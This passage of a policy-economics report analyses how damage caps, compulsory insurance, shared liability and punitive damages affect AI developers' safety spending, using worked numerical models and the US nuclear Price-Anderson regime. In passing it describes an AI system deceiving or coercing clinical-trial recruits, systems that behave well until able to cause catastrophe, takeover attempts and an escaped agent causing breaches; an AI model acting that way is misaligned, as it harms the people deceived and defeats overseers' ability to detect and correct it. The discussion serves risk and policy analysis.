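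Insurance for AI catastrophes is scarcer. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of it, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He thought developers would probably find no sellers for coverage much above $500 million.

Those prices are high compared with the illustrative case. At an index of 0.74, a $500 million policy would pay an average of $300 million per event. If events happen once in a hundred years, expected claims are $3 million a year, or 0.6% of the limit. A price of $30 million to $50 million would make sense if insurers expected an event every six to ten years, or if they were charging mostly for uncertainty. A charge for uncertainty makes building AI more expensive, but developers gain from taking care only if they can lower the charge by showing that their models are safe.

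The next table shows how much different amounts of cover, added to a developer's own assets, would raise its expected liability.

| Developer's assets | Added cover | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | 21% | 92% | 203% |
| $50 billion | $2 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 11% |
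| $50 billion | $150 billion | 1.5% | 19% | 51% |

At a tail index of 0.74, requiring developers to carry as much coverage as insurers could plausibly sell would triple a small startup's expected liability, but it would raise that of a developer with $50 billion by only 11%.

Trout reached a similar conclusion by comparing $20 billion with the assets of the leading companies, and it surprised him. In 2024 he had treated developers' inability to pay as the main problem that insurance would solve. By 2025 he thought other causes of underinvestment in safety, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, mattered at least as much. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

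Trout's newer proposal therefore requires less cover and focuses more on who provides it. A few frontier developers would have to buy at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, without the usual exclusions for events such as infrastructure failure. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive's money already belongs to the developer, so it adds nothing to collectible assets. Trout hopes the developers would form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and lend it their engineers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

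### Losses too large for insurers

Trout and colleagues expect cover for AI agents to reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider them nearly uninsurable in ordinary private markets. For these losses, they suggest combining an industry mutual with catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop.

Catastrophe bonds are loans that investors lose if a specified disaster happens. The borrower sets aside the full amount in advance, which guarantees the money will be there but makes the bonds expensive. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Under a backstop, the government pays for losses above the private layers, as it does for nuclear power in the United States.

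If taxpayers provide a layer of cover for free, L(payment limit) still measures what victims receive, but no longer measures what the developer expects to pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for this cover through a fee on each large training run. In the illustrative case, with an index of 0.74 and one event in a hundred years, the expected harm above $200 billion is $112 million a year. A fee of that size would charge the developer in advance for harm it could not pay for after a disaster.

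The amount falls to $49 million a year if the maximum harm is $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion, and rises to $226 million if it is $1,000 trillion. Trout would get the estimates from a regular survey of experts, including those who work for the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, a method that rewards honesty if people expect most others to be honest. Because developers want low fees, he suggests ignoring answers from a developer's own experts when setting its fee.

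Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* summarizes his plan for shared residual liability. If one frontier developer can't pay for all the harm from a catastrophe, the others must pay the rest. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, much as riskier American banks pay more for deposit insurance. The formula for these shares might use computing power and AI revenue. The scheme could supplement commercial insurance, which would only raise the level of harm at which the scheme starts.

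Suppose the developers with $50 billion and $500 billion are the only members. At an index of 0.74, an accident caused by the poorer developer still costs it $1.65 billion on average, and now also costs the richer one an average of $1.67 billion. An accident caused by the richer developer costs the poorer one an average of only $88 million, because the richer developer rarely runs out of money.

The developer that causes a disaster still pays no more than it owns, but its rivals now lose money from its carelessness. Friedman expects them to monitor it, share safety techniques or set up a mutual insurer. A formula that sets each company's share by computing power and revenue gives them only a limited reason to be careful themselves, since a company could lower its share by shrinking but not by making its models safer. A low cap on damages would also stop the scheme from working. With a $20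 billion cap, both developers could always pay their own damages, so neither would ever owe anything for the other's.

### Weil's punitive damages

Insurance and shared liability increase the money available after a disaster, but Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He would instead have courts charge developers for the largest risks when smaller accidents happen, by adding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss) in cases that could have gone much worse.

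His example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, and they become ill and sue. The case shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and its developer could not have been sure that this tendency would come to light through such limited harm.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages in one plaintiff's case:

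S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, measured when the developer trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uncollectible risk. If precautions that halve the risk of that kind of injury also halve the uncollectible risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uncollectible risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all collectible harms.

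To connect the formula to the earlier calculation, suppose first that EP equals EA. The plaintiff then receives CP in ordinary damages plus N × CP/CT in punitive damages, which multiplies the award by 1 + N/CT. If collectible harm is what the developer could pay, CT is the probability of an event times L(A), and N is the same probability times L(M) − L(A). The probability cancels, which leaves

multiplier = 1 + [L(M) − L(A)]/L(A) = L(M)/L(A).

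In the illustrative case, where the developer has $100 billion of assets and the tail index is 0.74, the damages multiplier is $13.7 billion divided by $2.03 billion, or about 6.7. The developer would pay about $6.7 billion for an accident that does $1 billion of harm.

The ratio EP/EA directs more of the extra damages to cases with a higher EP. Suppose half of collectible harm comes from deceptive agents, with an EP of 1, and half from chatbots that misstate facts, with an EP of 0.2. The average, EA, is 0.6. Punitive damages would be 9.5 times the plaintiff's loss in the deception cases and 1.9 times in the chatbot cases.

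Under the formula, a developer also cannot lower its total punitive damages by avoiding only small accidents. If the developer halves CT but leaves N unchanged, the punitive damages in each remaining case double.

### The asset limit applies again

Multiplied awards reach the limit of a developer's assets sooner. With a multiplier k, the developer pays kX or A, whichever is smaller. That equals k times the smaller of X and A/k, so the average payment is

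k × L(A/k) = 6.7 × L($14.9 billion) = $7.6 billion.

With the multiplier, the average payment is about 3.7 times the $2.03 billion without it, rather than 6.7 times, and covers 55% of expected harm. A multiplier of about 16 would raise the average payment to the full $13.7 billion, but any accident above roughly $6 billion would then cost the developer everything it has. Liability would give the developer no reason to keep an accident from growing beyond that size.

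A $10 billion cap on total damages, including punitive damages, reduces the average payment from $7.6 billion to $3.3 billion, which removes more than three-quarters of the increase from the multiplier.

| Tail index (α) | Multiplier | Average payment, ordinary damages | Multiplied damages | Multiplied damages with a $10 billion cap on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.02 | $294 million | $300 million | $286 million |
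| 1 | 1.9 | $791 million | $1.36 billion | $933 million |
| 0.74 | 6.7 | $2.03 billion | $7.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 32 | $6.22 billion | $32.6 billion | $8.1 billion |

The wording of the cap therefore matters. A cap that limited ordinary damages but not punitive damages would reduce the $7.6 billion by less than 1%.

Unlike the share of liability that a cap removes, the multiplier also depends on the maximum harm. At an index of 0.74, the multiplier is 3.6 if the maximum is $10 trillion and 12 if it is $1,000 trillion. A jury would in effect have to put a figure on the worst possible disaster. In the AXRP interview, Weil says juries can be inaccurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. That holds only for awards the developer can pay, because a payment limit keeps high and low errors from cancelling out, as with underwriters' cost estimates.

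Trout objects that punitive damages for harm that never happened would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also thinks the signal is too indirect, and that a developer might prefer to spend its money on lawyers. Weil concedes much of the legal point, because courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and he thinks they are unlikely to change this without legislation.

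### If few smaller cases come first

Weil's method depends on smaller accidents for which courts can award the damages. The most dangerous systems might not cause any, because a capable system could behave well until it was able to do enormous harm.

In one of Weil's examples, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the system has a 50% chance of causing one smaller case first, the punitive damages in that case must be $2 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal that harm. If the chance of a smaller case is one in a thousand, the damages must be $1 trillion. A developer with $100 billion could pay the required damages only if that chance were at least about 1%.

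Weil replies that the method needs only one likely case per system, and that developers who expect to pay may prevent the smaller accidents and never owe anything. He expects some warnings because takeover attempts may fail and some systems may pursue one narrow goal even if they will be caught. But he acknowledges that developers might eliminate the small accidents without fixing the larger danger. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that his method would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings.

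He would therefore also require liability insurance, so that a cautious insurer must approve a system before its release. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers this to letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. But requiring insurance brings back the problem that insurers will sell only limited cover. It also conflicts somewhat with punitive damages, since Trout and colleagues point out that limiting or banning them would make AI liability easier to insure.

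Chen's economic model supports part of Weil's idea. In the model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can increase social welfare, even when it discourages some research. But when research could specifically reduce extreme risks, liability alone can't produce the best result, and regulation may do better.

### The rule that a cap replaces

How much deterrence a cap removes depends on the rule it replaces. The table shows the effect of a plain $20 billion cap on the developer with $50 billion, at an index of 0.74. In each row, the cap replaces a different rule and leaves an average payment of $1.24 billion per event. The insurance row assumes that premiums fully reflect care.

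| Rule without the cap | Average payment per event | Share the cap removes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $1.65 billion | 25% |
| Compulsory insurance up to $200 billion | $2.49 billion | 50% |
| Damages multiplied by L(M)/L(A), here 8.3 | $6.9 billion | 82% |

The larger percentages are relevant only if a legislature might adopt those rules. Insurers don't sell $200 billion of cover, and Weil himself says courts probably won't adopt the punitive damages he proposes. For most developers today, the realistic alternative to a cap is ordinary damages, often under a negligence standard.

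That comparison can favour a cap if the same law introduces strict liability. Suppose victims could prove negligence in only a third of accidents, whatever their size. Without a cap, the developer would expect to pay $550 million per accident. Strict liability with a $20 billion cap would more than double this, to $1.24 billion. The developer would still pay less in the largest disasters for which a court would have found it negligent. At this index, switching from uncapped negligence to capped strict liability increases expected liability whenever victims could prove negligence in fewer than about 75% of accidents.

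## From expected liability to safety spending

A cap that halves a developer's expected liability may cut its safety spending by much less than half, yet double the risk of a disaster. Both effects depend on how much each extra dollar of safety spending reduces the risk.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard model of a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do. His example is an electric utility that has $100 million in assets and could build a nuclear plant. An accident might cost billions of dollars, but the utility can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

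The firm chooses the amount of care, s, that minimises its total cost:

s + p(s) × L(payment limit)

Here p(s) is the probability of an accident. It falls as the firm spends more on safety, but each further dollar reduces it by less. In Shavell's version, every accident does the same harm, which exceeds the firm's assets, so L is the payment limit.

The firm stops spending on care when one more dollar would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar. A lower liability cap reduces what the firm saves by preventing an accident, so under strict liability its spending on care falls steadily as the cap falls. Spending reaches zero when even the first dollar would reduce expected liability by less than a dollar.

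### Baker's $5 trillion disaster

Baker used this kind of calculation to answer Dean Ball's argument that AI companies have "little incentive" to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them anyway. His hypothetical company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage and can lose at most $400 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company's expected liability is $40 million.

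If $500 million of precautions would eliminate the risk, and each dollar worked as well as the last, a dollar of care would save the company eight cents. It would spend nothing. Baker considers it more realistic that the first precautions achieve the most. His results correspond to a tenfold fall in the probability for every $20 million spent:

p(s) = p₀ × e^(−s/k), where k = $20 million/ln 10 = $8.69 million.

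The firm's cheapest choice is then

s = k × ln(p₀ × payment limit/k).

For the company, p₀ × the payment limit is $40 million, so it spends $8.69 million × ln(40/8.69), or $13.3 million, on safety. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would spend $35.2 million, the best amount for society.

Spending $13.3 million on care reduces the probability to about 1 in 46,000 and expected harm to $109 million. Baker gives the remaining cost to society as $122 million, which matches the sum of expected harm and spending. Spending $35.2 million would reduce the probability to about 1 in 576,000 and expected harm to $8.7 million.

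Ball and Baker can both find support in these numbers. The company has 8% of the incentive society would want it to have. It still spends 38% of the right amount, because the early precautions reduce risk so much for their cost, and this spending cuts the probability of disaster by a factor of almost five. But the remaining risk is 12.5 times what it should be.

### Adding a cap

A cap replaces the $400 billion in Baker's example with a smaller number.

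| Cap | Safety spending | Remaining probability | Remaining expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any cap above $400 billion | $13.3 million | 1 in 46,000 | $109 million |
| $200 billion | $7.2 million | 1 in 23,000 | $217 million |
| $100 billion | $1.2 million | 1 in 11,500 | $434 million |
| $87 billion or less | Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million |

After the company's safety spending, the probability of disaster equals k divided by the payment limit. Halving the limit therefore doubles that probability, as long as the company still spends something on safety. The $200 billion cap saves the company $6 million in precautions and adds $109 million to society's expected losses.

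The price of safety in this example is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If a tenfold reduction in risk cost $1 billion, Baker's company would spend nothing on safety with or without a cap. If it cost that much and the initial risk were 1 in 100, the company would spend $964 million without a cap and $663 million with a $200 billion cap. The cap would again double the remaining risk.

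When accidents vary in size, L(payment limit) replaces the single payment. The next table uses the earlier example of a developer with $100 billion of assets and a $10 billion cap. It assumes that harmful events would happen once in a hundred years without precautions, and that each $5 million spent per year on care makes them ten times rarer.

| Tail index (α) | Share of liability removed | Yearly care without the cap | Yearly care with the cap | Increase in the frequency of events |
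|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.7% | $0.66 million | $0.55 million | 5% |
| 1 | 29% | $2.8 million | $2.1 million | 41% |
| 0.74 | 51% | $4.9 million | $3.3 million | 106% |
| 0.5 | 69% | $7.3 million | $4.7 million | 228% |

For precautions that make every accident less likely, lost deterrence should be measured by the share of liability the cap removes, not by the removed liability as a share of expected harm. At an index of 0.5, the cap removes liability equal to only 2.2% of expected harm, but events become more than three times as frequent.

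### Would a cap above $200 billion change care?

Trout claims that a cap far above $200 billion would lower activity but not increase care. He bases this on his view that safety investment for heavy-tailed risks is "likely inelastic", meaning it responds little to higher stakes, but he gives no estimate of how strongly it responds.

In Baker's example, safety spending becomes less responsive as the stakes rise. Each doubling of the payment limit adds $6 million, which is an 83% increase when the limit rises from $200 billion to $400 billion, but only 17% when it rises from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. Each doubling still halves the risk, so the limit can have a large effect on safety even when spending is inelastic.

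This isn't peculiar to Baker's curve. Suppose that the probability falls as a power of spending, so that doubling the spending always cuts the risk by the same proportion. The effects of doubling the payment limit are then:

| Effect of doubling care on the risk | Increase in spending when the limit doubles | Fall in risk when the limit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 21% | 68% | 16% |
| Falls by 50% | 41% | 29% |
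| Falls by 88% | 19% | 41% |

Safety spending responds least to liability where precautions work best, because a little extra spending greatly reduces risk. To show that a higher cap would not improve safety, Trout would need evidence that greater liability would not reduce the risk itself.

That could be true if developers don't know how to prevent the remaining disasters. Suppose half of the 1 in 10,000 risk comes from failures that no known precaution can stop, and the other half falls tenfold for every $2 million spent on care. A company with $400 billion to lose spends $2.7 million without a cap and $2.1 million with a $200 billion cap. The cap raises the total probability of disaster by only 4%. Further liability could then reduce the risk mainly by leading the company to build or release fewer systems, as Trout expects.

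Even so, a developer can pay for research into failures it doesn't yet know how to prevent. A discovery that eliminated this half of the risk would reduce the company's expected liability by $20 million without a cap and $10 million with one. Whether the cap changes the company's decision to fund the research depends on what the research costs and whether rivals could copy the result for free.

Trout's claim is also more likely to hold if the tail is thinner. At a tail index of 1.5, a developer with $500 billion of assets expects to pay almost the same per event with a $200 billion cap as without one, so it has little reason to change its precautions. At 0.74, the same cap would raise the probability of an event by 30% if precautions affected that probability as they do in Baker's example.

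### Care under negligence

Under negligence, a developer can also avoid liability by taking the care the court requires. Shavell assumes courts require the socially best amount of care. The developer complies if doing so costs less than taking less care and risking a judgment.

A cap changes nothing as long as complying is still cheaper for the developer. If the cap is below a critical level, the developer stops complying and takes only as much care as it would under strict liability. The following figures are for a $1 trillion disaster with the same initial probability and precautions as in Baker's example.

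| Payment limit | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $13.3 million | $21.2 million |
| $370 billion | $12.6 million | $21.2 million |
| $360 billion | $12.3 million | $12.3 million |
| $200 billion | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |

With these precautions, the critical limit is about 37% of the harm, or $368 billion. A cap slightly below that limit abruptly cuts spending on care by more than $8 million. For a $5 trillion disaster, the critical limit is $1.84 trillion, so Baker's company would choose to be negligent even without a cap. A negligence rule therefore protects care from a cap only if the harm is not too many times larger than what the developer can pay.

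A more lenient court can make the negligence rule less sensitive to a cap. If the court required only $10 million of care against the $5 trillion disaster, the company would comply under any cap above about $101 billion, so it would spend $10 million with or without a $200 billion cap. Under strict liability, it would spend $13.3 million without the $200 billion cap and $7.2 million with it. Which rule leads to more safety spending therefore depends on whether there is a cap.

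These sharp thresholds also depend on the developer knowing what the court will demand. If juries are unpredictable, some companies will stop complying before the critical limit and others will keep a margin of safety, so care will fall more gradually.

Lawyers disagree about which liability rule suits AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run, partly because it is flexible and gives more weight to benefits to people other than the developer. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants courts to apply strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. He argues that advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay nothing for that remaining risk, so a cap on damages could not weaken the developer's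 incentive to avoid it.

### Preventing accidents and limiting their size

In Shavell's model, a firm can only make accidents less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest add precautions that make accidents smaller, and find that a payment limit affects these quite differently from precautions that make accidents less likely. The AI measures in the table roughly correspond to their four kinds of precaution.

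| What care reduces | Their example | Similar AI measure | Effect of a low payment limit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | A pilot's care in avoiding a crash | Protecting model weights from theft | Too little care |
| Size only | Making less noise at night | Shutting down an escaped agent quickly | No care |
| Both, through one measure | Driving more slowly | Restricting which systems an agent can use | Too little care |
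| Each, through separate measures | Navigation equipment and lifeboats | Containment and an emergency shutdown system | No care to limit size; too little or too much to prevent accidents |

An incident in July 2026 shows why limiting the size of an accident can be valuable. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, and later disclosed that several other public services had been breached too. The known theft, of answers to a test of hacking ability, was fairly harmless. Better monitoring might have ended the episode sooner, even if it could not have prevented the first intrusion.

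A limit on what a developer must pay can eliminate its financial reward for buying a system that reduces damage. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an escaped agent does $300 billion of damage, and a $100 million shutdown system would reduce that damage to $50 billion. The system cuts expected harm by $250 million, which is more than its price. A developer with $400 billion could pay for all the damage, so the system reduces its expected liability by the full $250 million and it buys the system. If its payments were limited to $50 billion, it would owe the same amount with or without the system, so buying it would save nothing.

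With a $200 billion cap, the developer saves $150 million and still buys the system. With a $100 billion cap, it saves only $50 million and doesn't. The general condition is

payment limit ≥ harm with the precaution + cost of the precaution/probability.

Here the right-hand side is $50 billion plus $100 billion, so any cap below $150 billion eliminates the precaution. This is true even though the developer could pay for the reduced accident in full at a $100 billion cap.

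Restricting AI agents reduces both the probability and the size of an accident. A developer that expects to hit its payment limit gains only from making the accident less likely, not from making it smaller, so it may restrict its agents somewhat, but less than it should.

When safety measures are separate, a cap can make accidents rarer and still increase the harm. Suppose the shutdown system costs $10 million, and the developer can also reduce the probability of an accident, initially 1 in 1,000, by a factor of ten for every $20 million it spends on containment.

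| | No cap | $100 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the shutdown system | Yes | No |
| Spending on containment | $15.2 million | $21.2 million |
| Probability of an accident | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 11,500 |
| Harm if one happens | $50 billion | $300 billion |
| Expected harm | $8.7 million | $26.1 million |

Under the cap, the developer saves money by not buying the shutdown system. Each accident then costs the developer $100 billion instead of $50 billion, so it spends more on preventing accidents. Accidents become half as frequent but expected harm triples, so counting accidents would wrongly suggest that the cap had improved safety.

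Dari Mattiacci and de Geest expect less clear-cut results in practice, because developers only partly control how large an accident becomes. The next table compares several precautions when harm varies at random, assuming the illustrative $10 billion cap, $100 billion of assets and a tail index of 0.74. All savings are averages per event.

| What the precaution does | Saving without the cap | Saving with the cap | Share of the reward removed |
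|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents half of accidents below $1 billion | $117 million | $117 million | 0% |
| Prevents half of all accidents | $1.02 billion | $494 million | 51% |
| Halves the harm from every accident | $788 million | $369 million | 53% |
| Prevents all accidents above $100 billion | $603 million | $60 million | 90% |
| Stops every accident from exceeding $10 billion | $1.04 billion | Nothing | 100% |

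The cap reduces the developer's reward for halving the size of every accident by about the same share as its reward for preventing half of them, because many accidents are small enough that shrinking them still lowers what the developer pays. The cap most weakens the incentive to fund safeguards that work only against the largest disasters. A developer with a limited safety budget would have a reason to move money from those safeguards to ones that prevent ordinary accidents, such as the misstatements and product failures that lead to most lawsuits today.

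### Paying for care from the same assets

A developer that spends money on safety has less left to lose in court. The economist T. R. Beard identified this effect in 1990, and it can make a firm with limited assets take more care. Shavell excludes this effect by assuming that precautions don't reduce the assets available for damages, as when care consists of paying attention.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why a firm that would lose everything it has left in an accident may spend more on care than is socially optimal. Each dollar the firm spends on care is a dollar that victims can't collect, so it costs the firm only $(1 − p), where p is the probability of an accident. If p is 20%, care is effectively a fifth cheaper for the firm.

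For rare disasters the discount is tiny. In Baker's example, where the remaining probability of an accident is about 1 in 46,000, it is worth roughly two thousandths of a cent per dollar. It would raise the company's $13.3 million of spending on care by about $190. But that spending also leaves the company with slightly less to lose in an accident, which lowers the best amount by about $290, for a net fall of about $100.

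The effect could matter for a small startup that expects frequent lawsuits, but only if no liability cap binds. If the cap is below the assets the firm has left after spending on care, spending another dollar on care doesn't reduce the damages it would pay. For this reason, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest consider Shavell's assumption realistic for legal caps.

### Activity levels

Under strict liability, a developer releases a system if the profit exceeds its spending on care plus its expected liability. For Baker's company, that total is $22 million without a cap and $15.9 million with a $200 billion cap. The company would therefore release a system that earns $20 million only with the cap, although the release would expose other people to $217 million of expected harm.

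Such small sums would rarely change the plans of a company with revenue in the billions. They are small because, in the example, spending $20 million cuts the risk tenfold. If a release carried a 1 in 100 chance of a $5 trillion disaster and no precaution could reduce it, the company's expected liability would be $4 billion without a cap and $2 billion with one, a difference that could easily determine whether the company went ahead with the release.

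Under negligence, a developer that takes due care pays for none of the harm it causes, so even one with unlimited assets may do too much of a risky activity. Shavell makes this point about his own model, though he finds that negligence is better at inducing care. Unless courts treat the decision to release a dangerous system as negligent in itself, negligence provides no incentive to limit activity, so a cap cannot remove one.

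### Losses other than damages

Developers have reasons besides liability to avoid disasters, such as keeping their customers and investors. In the AXRP interview, Weil mentions the most basic one, that people who destroy the world also kill themselves. He adds that the risk of their own deaths doesn't weigh on them as heavily as the deaths of eight billion people should.

If V is what the developer's owners would lose apart from damages, they minimise

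s + p(s) × [L(payment limit) + V].

A cap reduces L, so its effect depends partly on how large V is and whether the owners would keep it after a capped judgment. If a $400 billion judgment bankrupted Baker's $800 billion company, its owners would lose the full $800 billion, twice the figure he uses to calculate their incentive. The table compares three assumptions about the other $400 billion under a $200 billion cap.

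| What happens to the other $400 billion | Owners' loss without the cap | Owners' loss with the cap | Care without the cap | Care with the cap | Remaining probability with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in Baker's calculation | $400 billion | $200 billion | $13.3 million | $7.2 million | 2 times as high |
| The disaster itself destroys it | $800 billion | $600 billion | $19.3 million | $16.8 million | 1.33 times as high |
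| Only bankruptcy destroys it | $800 billion | $200 billion | $19.3 million | $7.2 million | 4 times as high |

A cap weakens deterrence less than the liability figures suggest if customers would abandon the company after a disaster whatever a court did. It weakens deterrence more than they suggest if customers would stay with a company that survived, because the cap then protects the company's future profits as well as its cash. Most cases probably fall between these two. A developer of widely used software might keep many of its customers after a disaster, while a developer that had released an engineered virus probably would not.

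AI developers also partly share a reputation. In his 2025 article, Trout worries that an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, would damage every developer's reputation. The developer responsible would suffer only part of that loss, so concern for its own reputation would not make it careful enough. Trout also says the prospect of a government rescue weakens incentives. Managers who expect a rescue have less to fear from an uncapped judgment, so a cap removes less of their incentive to be careful.

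Racing, by contrast, raises the cost of safety work. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes frontier companies as in an intense race, with plausibly enormous advantages for whoever is first. Suppose each dollar spent on safety also delays a release enough to lose two dollars of profit. Baker's company would then spend $3.7 million on safety without a cap and nothing with a $200 billion cap. The cap would raise the remaining risk by 54%, compared with 100% in the absence of racing, but only because racing would already have tripled that risk.

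The company would spend nothing on care even without a cap if each dollar of care cost it more than about $4.60 in total, or if its founders underestimated the probability of disaster by a factor of more than 4.6. In either case, a cap on damages would not change the company's care, though it could matter later if the race slowed or a near miss changed the founders' minds.

### If regulation makes up the difference

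A regulator could also require the care that liability no longer encourages. Baker considers the case where a dollar of required spending achieves only half as much as a dollar a company chooses to spend, which seems plausible if rules force every developer to buy the same safeguards. Suppose a regulator knows the risk and requires the best amount of extra care beyond what the company in his example would take voluntarily.

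| | Voluntary care | Required extra care | Remaining expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no regulation | $13.3 million | None | $109 million | $122 million |
| $200 billion cap, no regulation | $7.2 million | None | $217 million | $224 million |
| No cap, with regulation | $13.3 million | $31.8 million | $17.4 million | $62.5 million |
| $200 billion cap, with regulation | $7.2 million | $43.9 million | $17.4 million | $68.5 million |

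The cap costs society $103 million without regulation but $6 million with it, because the regulator replaces the lost care, though at twice the price. The lower figure assumes that the regulator can tell which precautions work, and Weil doubts that regulators can do this yet for frontier AI.

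## What capped and judgment-proof industries show

The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. Economists' estimates of how much the cap saves reactor owners range from $600,000 to $60 million per reactor per year. The cap rose between the estimates, but most of the difference comes from how each one treats very large accidents. The estimates don't measure whether the cap makes anyone less careful. Evidence on that comes from oil drilling, manufacturing and hospitals.

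### The Price-Anderson Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the United States compensates the public for nuclear accidents. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors split the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise each share to $165.9 million, bringing the total, including the site's insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more.

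Owners pay their shares in installments of at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of the worst accidents could wait almost seven years for the full amount. After a severe radioactive release, owners lose most of their legal defenses. Trout modeled his proposal for AI on this combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap.

The liability limit also depends on how an event is defined. Three reactors released radiation in the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In a similar accident at an American site, the shared layer would apply once for each reactor, raising the limit from $16.3 billion to $47.8 billion.

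The $16.3 billion limit applies to the whole industry. If a single reactor had an accident, its insurer would pay the first $500 million, and its owner would pay at most $166 million. Once damage passes $500 million, each further dollar costs that owner about a cent. Treating $16.3 billion as one owner's limit would therefore greatly overstate that owner's incentive to prevent a large accident.

Contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites are liable for up to $16.6 billion, but the government reimburses them for all of it. Their incentive to operate safely therefore has to come from fines and, for employees who knowingly break safety rules, criminal penalties.

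### Pricing the cap from insurance premiums

Without a cap, owners would have to insure against larger accidents or bear the risk. Economists call the amount the cap saves them a subsidy. In this report's notation, the subsidy is the probability of an accident times L(M) − L(c), plus an allowance for the insurer's costs.

Some people have denied that this is a subsidy, because no accident has ever cost more than the limit. Anthony Heyes, one of the economists who estimated the subsidy's size, replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

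Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, were the first to put a number on it. They had two pieces of information: the premium for the first $160 million of cover, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They assumed that damage follows a log-logistic distribution, in which the probability of more than q dollars of damage in a year is

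P(X > q) = 1/(1 + e^a × q^b).

For large accidents, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the probability falls in proportion to q^(−b), as in a Pareto distribution with tail index b. Two facts are enough to determine a and b, and the fitted curve then gives the expected damage above the cap. Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year under the $560 million limit in force until 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

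In a comment also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found a mistake that had inflated these figures by a factor of between four and ten. The insurer paid the first $160 million of damage from every accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it paid only for accidents that did less damage than that. Part of the premium, which reflects L($160 million), therefore pays for big accidents, so those must be rarer than Dubin and Rothwell had calculated. The corrected subsidy was $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

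The corrected figures are also inconsistent with the two conditions that *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) gives for the curve. The insurer's expected payment on the first $160 million is $280,000 per reactor-year, and the probability of an accident above $10 billion is 8 in 10 million. Solving both exactly gives a tail index of about 1.24, which puts expected damage above the limit at only $67,000 per reactor-year before the change and $36,000 after it. Even with 30% of the premium set aside for the insurer's costs, the published figures are more than 40 times too high for this curve.

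The way Heyes and Liston-Heyes fitted a and b may explain the gap. They took the ratio of the two sides of the premium equation, did the same for the probability equation, and looked for values of a and b that made the product of the two ratios close to one. They say this brings both ratios close to one, but the product is also one if the first ratio is 100 and the second is a hundredth.

The accident record is also evidence against the higher figure. For the subsidy to be $13.3 million, an accident would have to do more than $560 million of damage to the public about once per thousand reactor-years, or roughly once a decade with 95 reactors. The Congressional Research Service reports that no American accident has exhausted even the first layer of insurance.

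### A worst case that determines the answer

Canada's example shows how much the assumed worst case can matter. Canadian law limited an operator's liability to C$75 million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the same method to a reactor in Ontario and, because experts disagreed about the worst accident, repeated the calculation for different assumptions about its cost and annual probability.

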